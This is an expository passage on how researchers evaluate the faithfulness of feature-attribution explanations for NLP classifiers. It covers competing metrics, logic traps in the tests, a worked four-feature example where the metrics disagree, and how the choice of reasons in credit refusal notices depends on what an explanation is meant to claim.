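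This view makes the conflict between metrics a practical problem that experiments can solve, but it has trouble ranking attributions that are neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful. Chan and colleagues call an attribution faithful if the tokens it identifies truly contribute to the decision, and unfaithful if it is completely irrelevant to the decision. These definitions are enough to rank random scores lowest, but they don't settle whether a word that is sufficient for the prediction contributes more than a word that is necessary for it.

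In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg also want to separate faithfulness from other criteria, especially plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge's trust in it has legal consequences.

They also reject testing whether people make better decisions when they see the explanations, although this test looks more objective. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the explanation looked sensible, so their decisions would improve, even though none of the explanations described what the model did.

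Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Researchers mostly use these assumptions to refute a method by finding a case that violates one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so there will always be inputs on which the two diverge, and a yes-or-no standard would reject every method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They leave defining a formal measure of faithfulness to future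 work.

Diagnosticity meets part of this request. It requires only that two explanations be ranked by faithfulness, which suits a property that comes in degrees. But a ranking doesn't provide a threshold. An attribution could be more faithful than random scores on almost every text and still not be faithful enough for the judge.

### Lists of properties

Other researchers think a good explanation needs several properties, so a single score is not enough to judge one. Atanasova and colleagues test for five. One is confidence indication, which measures how well the attribution predicts the classifier's confidence. The table lists the other four.

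| Property | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with human rationales | Overlap between the highest-scored tokens and the words that annotators marked |
| Faithfulness | Fall in the classifier's performance as they mask 0, 10, 20 and up to 100% of the tokens, highest scores first |
| Rationale consistency | Whether two models with similar internal activations on a text also get similar attributions |
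| Dataset consistency | Whether two texts that produce similar activations in one model also get similar attributions |

In their results, explanations with high faithfulness did not reliably have high human agreement, so they treat the two as separate. They include human agreement because they assume that people find explanations with high agreement easier to understand, but they acknowledge that agreement doesn't show an explanation is right about the model.

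The faithfulness measure scores an attribution by how much the classifier's performance drops when the attribution's top words are masked. This breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because performance depends on those labels. If masking the top words turns a wrong prediction into a right one, performance rises and the attribution scores lower, even though it found the words that caused the mistake.

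Atanasova and colleagues also rescale the results for the five properties and average them. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.517, higher than four of the nine versions of real methods. Occlusion, for example, averaged 0.323. An average lets a good result on one property make up for a bad result on another, so it can't show whether an explanation meets every requirement.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects mathematical definitions of the properties a good explanation should have from the literature and finds that nearly all of them fall into four groups. Robustness means that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. Faithfulness means that the explanation accurately reflects how the model works. Complexity is the mental effort needed to understand the explanation, and should be low. Homogeneity means that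 a property such as faithfulness is equally high for different groups, such as women and men.

They argue that no explanation can have all of these properties in full, because improving one often harms another:

- A more faithful explanation of a complicated model tends to be more complex, and simplifying it discards part of what the model did.
- An explanation that never changes is perfectly robust, but it is useless as an account of any particular prediction. Averaging the attributions of neighbouring inputs is a milder version of the same trade, and it can reduce faithfulness sharply.
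- Image methods that produce clean, simple heat maps can be insensitive to the labels that the network learned from, while plain saliency maps respond to the labels but are harder to read.
- Making explanations equally faithful for all groups can lower their average faithfulness. One proposal is to maximise faithfulness for the group that currently has the least.

These conflicts tend to occur but are not inevitable. Averaging over neighbouring inputs is guaranteed to increase faithfulness under some assumptions, and training a model to respond more smoothly can improve both robustness and faithfulness.

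Subhash and colleagues leave plausibility off their list of criteria. They argue that when an accurate explanation looks odd, it has served its purpose by exposing a problem with the model. This is a good reason not to require plausibility, though people may still need help to understand such an explanation.

They also choose the metric by the kind of error that matters, treating comprehensiveness as a check for unimportant features that the explanation includes and sufficiency as a check for important features that it omits. This match is loose. For example, in the 20-token toy text, a ten-token rationale with all three informative tokens and seven useless ones still has perfect comprehensiveness.

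### Three traps in the tests

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that common tests of attributions rest on faulty reasoning. They describe three traps and run an experiment on each.

A faithful explanation may differ from a human one, so it is a mistake to treat human explanations as the correct answer. In one experiment, BERT was trained on RACE, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension dataset, and reached an accuracy of 65.7%. When the questions were replaced with empty text, the model still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases. People need the question, so annotators would mark it as important, but a faithful attribution for this model might give it little weight. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend keeping human judgement out of faithfulness tests, which avoids this problem.

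Another mistake is to evaluate an attribution method with a metric that is in effect another attribution method, because a high score may then show only that the two are similar. For example, comprehensiveness overlaps with word omission. Ju and colleagues compared word omission with two other attribution methods on lines from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE scores a phrase by blanking out the rest of the sentence.

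| What the metric does | Measure | Word omission | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | Fall in probability (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes important words | Area under the probability curve (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces important words | Fall in probability (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces important words | Area under the probability curve (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
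| Blanks out unimportant words | Adapted fall measure (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Blanks out unimportant words | Adapted area measure (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method won when the metric altered the text in the way the method does. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such metrics to compare attribution methods. HEDGE's win is weaker evidence for this, because the last two metrics alter the unimportant words instead of the important ones. They therefore measure something closer to sufficiency, which may be why HEDGE won. The change of winner between word omission and Marg is stronger evidence, since only the way of altering the words changed.

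Ju and colleagues offer no remedy for this trap. Planted words are one, because they supply a known answer without a second attribution method.

A faithful attribution should change when the model reaches the same prediction for a different reason. To test robustness, researchers often replace a few words with synonyms and call the attribution method unreliable if the attribution changes while the prediction stays the same, even though the model's reason may have changed too.

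To show that this can happen, Ju and colleagues built a model in two parts, one that selects 20% of the words in a line and another that classifies the line from those words alone. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the prediction but changed the selection. By altering 10% of the words, they could make the model select entirely different words in 31.8% of the lines. With 20% altered, the figure was 50.5%. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, in a model with an unusual design, so they don't show how often the reasons for an ordinary classifier's predictions change.

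To avoid this problem, they suggest testing attributions on models that resist such word changes and leaving out low-confidence predictions. The consistency tests of Atanasova and colleagues are another way to avoid it, because they compare activations, and similar activations are better evidence of similar reasoning than identical predictions are. However, their measure averages over layers and neurons, which can hide differences.

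### Three metrics, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues show that metrics can conflict even when each is calculated perfectly. They compare sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity treats the attribution scores as predictions of how much the model's output will fall when features change. If the only changes are removals of single features, as in their example, it is

$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(a_j - \big[s(x) - s(x \setminus \{j\})\big]\Big)^2$$

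where $a_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $m$ is the number of features and $s$ is the model's output for the predicted class. Lower is better.

Their model has four features, all present in the input, and these outputs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |

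Dividing everything by 20 would turn the outputs into probabilities without changing any ranking. For each of three attributions, A, B and C, the rationale is the two highest-scored features.

| Attribution | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | **0** | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
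| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **20 − 7 = 13** | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | **20 − 1 = 19** |

A has an infidelity of zero because removing the features one at a time lowers the output by exactly 12, 3, 2 and 1. B has the best sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone keep the output at 7, the highest of the three rationales. C has the best comprehensiveness because the output falls to 1 without features 3 and 4. Any two of the metrics rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. For example, B has better sufficiency than C but worse comprehensiveness.

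The cause is interaction between features. Removing feature 3 lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. If contributions were independent, as the last of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions requires, sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not conflict. The outputs for the rationale and for the rest of the input would then add up to the outputs for the full input and the empty one, and rearranging gives

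$$\underbrace{s(x) - s(r)}_{\text{sufficiency}} = \big[s(x) - s(\varnothing)\big] - \underbrace{\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus r)\big]}_{\text{comprehensiveness}}$$

The middle term is the same for every rationale, so the rationale with the highest comprehensiveness would also have the lowest, and therefore best, sufficiency.

The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur in real classifiers. But the model isn't erratic, since adding a feature never lowers its output. Nor do the metrics' results contain errors that more data could correct.

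### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons metrics might disagree. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share one general idea but fill in its open details differently. Or they may agree on every detail and measure the same quantity with different errors. Diagnosticity is the right tool for the third case, measurement error, but Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from how researchers fill in the open details.

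One argument is that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and a list of words isn't a definite claim. If an explanation highlights "dull" and "endless", it may mean that the classifier needed those words or that those words would have been enough. An attribution's scores may be predictions of what happens when each word is removed, or they may only rank the words. Faithfulness is incompletely specified because it requires the claim to be true but doesn't determine which claim is being made.

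Shanklin and colleagues support the argument by rewriting eight published metrics in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs on which to run the model, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Every rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The metrics define different quantities, so Shanklin and colleagues don't regard the differences between them as errors in measuring one quantity.

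This evidence is weaker than the argument about claims. The common form includes only metrics that use the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so the eight metrics were bound to share that standard. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation would reject the standard, and that disagreement would be between rival ideas of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the three reasons can coexist and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

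This is why they say that a metric's reliability doesn't show that it measures the right thing. For the four-feature model, no reliability test could settle whether a user should choose B or C. The user first has to decide what the explanation should claim.

### The reasons for refusing a loan

How an explanation will be used can sometimes determine what it should describe. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered, but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. They write that the requirement is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application.

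Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons listed in a refusal notice when the decision is based on a machine-learning model. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's values, in every possible order, and averages the change in predicted risk from each factor. These averages, a form of Shapley value, add up to the total difference in predicted risk, and the factors with the largest averages are given as the reasons.

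The result depends on the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate the method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor, though the method allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval cutoff, because the notice should explain why this application fell short. One of the example methods in the official interpretation similarly compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

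The treatment of interacting factors is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

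Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also give conflicting results in this case. The table shows both for three possible notices, where the total difference from the reference profile is 9.5 points.

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **5.5** | **9.5 − 5.5 = 4** | 5.5 |
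| Late payments, credit use | 5 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | **7** |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 | 4 |

The notice that the Shapley method selects has the best sufficiency. A notice that lists late payments and credit use scores higher on comprehensiveness, because correcting both would remove 7 points. That notice is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

However, ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore give good grounds for choosing the reference profile but don't settle how to treat interactions between factors. Their approach identifies the choices a lender has to justify, but the law and the purpose of the notice may not decide every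 one.

### What a defender of diagnosticity can answer

A defender can accept that an explanation needs a definite claim and build the claim into the definition. Let $u \succ_c v$ mean that $u$ is more faithful than $v$ with respect to claim $c$. The hypothetical version is then

$$D_c(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ_c v)$$

If the claim $c$ is that the rationale alone supports the prediction, then B is more faithful than C in the four-feature model, and comprehensiveness gets that pair wrong. Users would choose the claim, then use diagnosticity to help choose the metric.

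Diagnosticity is informative only when the claim differs from what the metric computes. If the claim is that deleting a rationale's words lowers the probability, comprehensiveness computes the answer directly, so its diagnosticity is 1 by definition. Diagnosticity is more useful for a claim that no formula captures exactly, such as which words the classifier relied on when it read the intact text. Deletion tests that claim imperfectly, so its errors are worth measuring.

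A defender can also choose pairs whose order doesn't depend on the disputed details, such as pairs made with random scores or edited models. Zaman and Srivastava describe a model that correctly rejects the claim that Rihanna is a researcher because it treats her as a singer. An explanation that cites her album sales is irrelevant to that reasoning, and one that gives her the wrong occupation is false. Both are less faithful than an explanation that mentions her singing, whether the reader wants a sufficient reason or a necessary one.

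When the metrics that Zhao and Aletras tested ranked the attribution methods differently, the gaps between methods were only a few percentage points, so chance may explain part of the conflict. The remaining conflicts, in the four-feature model, are harder to dismiss as noise because chance plays no role in that model.

### Five explanations, three purposes

In an invented example, a lender's model refused an applicant. Filling in the form in capital letters raised the predicted risk most, and a short credit history also raised it. A steady job lowered it, and existing debts had no effect. The table compares five explanations of the refusal.

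| Explanation | Faithful? | Class-specific? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: scores drawn without consulting the model | Only by luck | No | Only by luck |
| Class-blind: "capital letters and steady job mattered" | Partly: it omits the direction | No | Partly |
| Faithful but implausible: "capital letters raised the risk" | Yes, for the main factor | Yes | No |
| Plausible but unfaithful: "existing debts raised the risk" | No | Only in appearance | Yes |
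| Faithful and class-specific: "capital letters and a short history raised the risk, and a steady job lowered it" | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The last explanation is only partly plausible because the model itself behaves oddly. A more plausible one would have to leave out the capital letters.

The necessary criteria depend on the reader's purpose. Two of the criteria below, robustness and equal faithfulness across groups, concern how explanations vary between inputs, so judging them requires more than one explanation.

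| Criterion | Debugging | Audit | Notice to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Class-specific | Necessary to explain why one class won | Necessary to see whether a factor helped or harmed | Necessary |
| Plausible | Not necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Short | Helpful | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Robust to small changes | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
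| Equally faithful across groups | Helpful | Necessary when testing for discrimination | Desirable |

For debugging, the explanation that names only the capital letters is probably the most valuable one in the grid, but a developer who screened explanations for plausibility would discard it. The developer can change each factor and see which way the risk moves, so even the class-blind explanation is a useful lead, and a few irrelevant factors do little harm. Subhash and colleagues make a similar point about a scientist who can rule out false leads but doesn't want to miss a real one.

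Omissions are a greater risk for an auditor. Subhash and colleagues describe attacks that make LIME and SHAP leave out important features, so the explanation of a model that uses a protected characteristic could look harmless. Even without an attack, explanations that are less faithful for one group can hide unfair treatment of that group. An auditor can read a long explanation, so completeness matters more than brevity.

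The applicant usually can't run the model, so errors in the notice are hard to detect. The class-blind explanation might lead the applicant to think that a steady job counted against the application, and the plausible but unfaithful one might lead them to pay off debts that didn't affect the decision. The explanation about capital letters would sound absurd, but the applicant could fill in the form again in ordinary letters and would have good grounds for a complaint.
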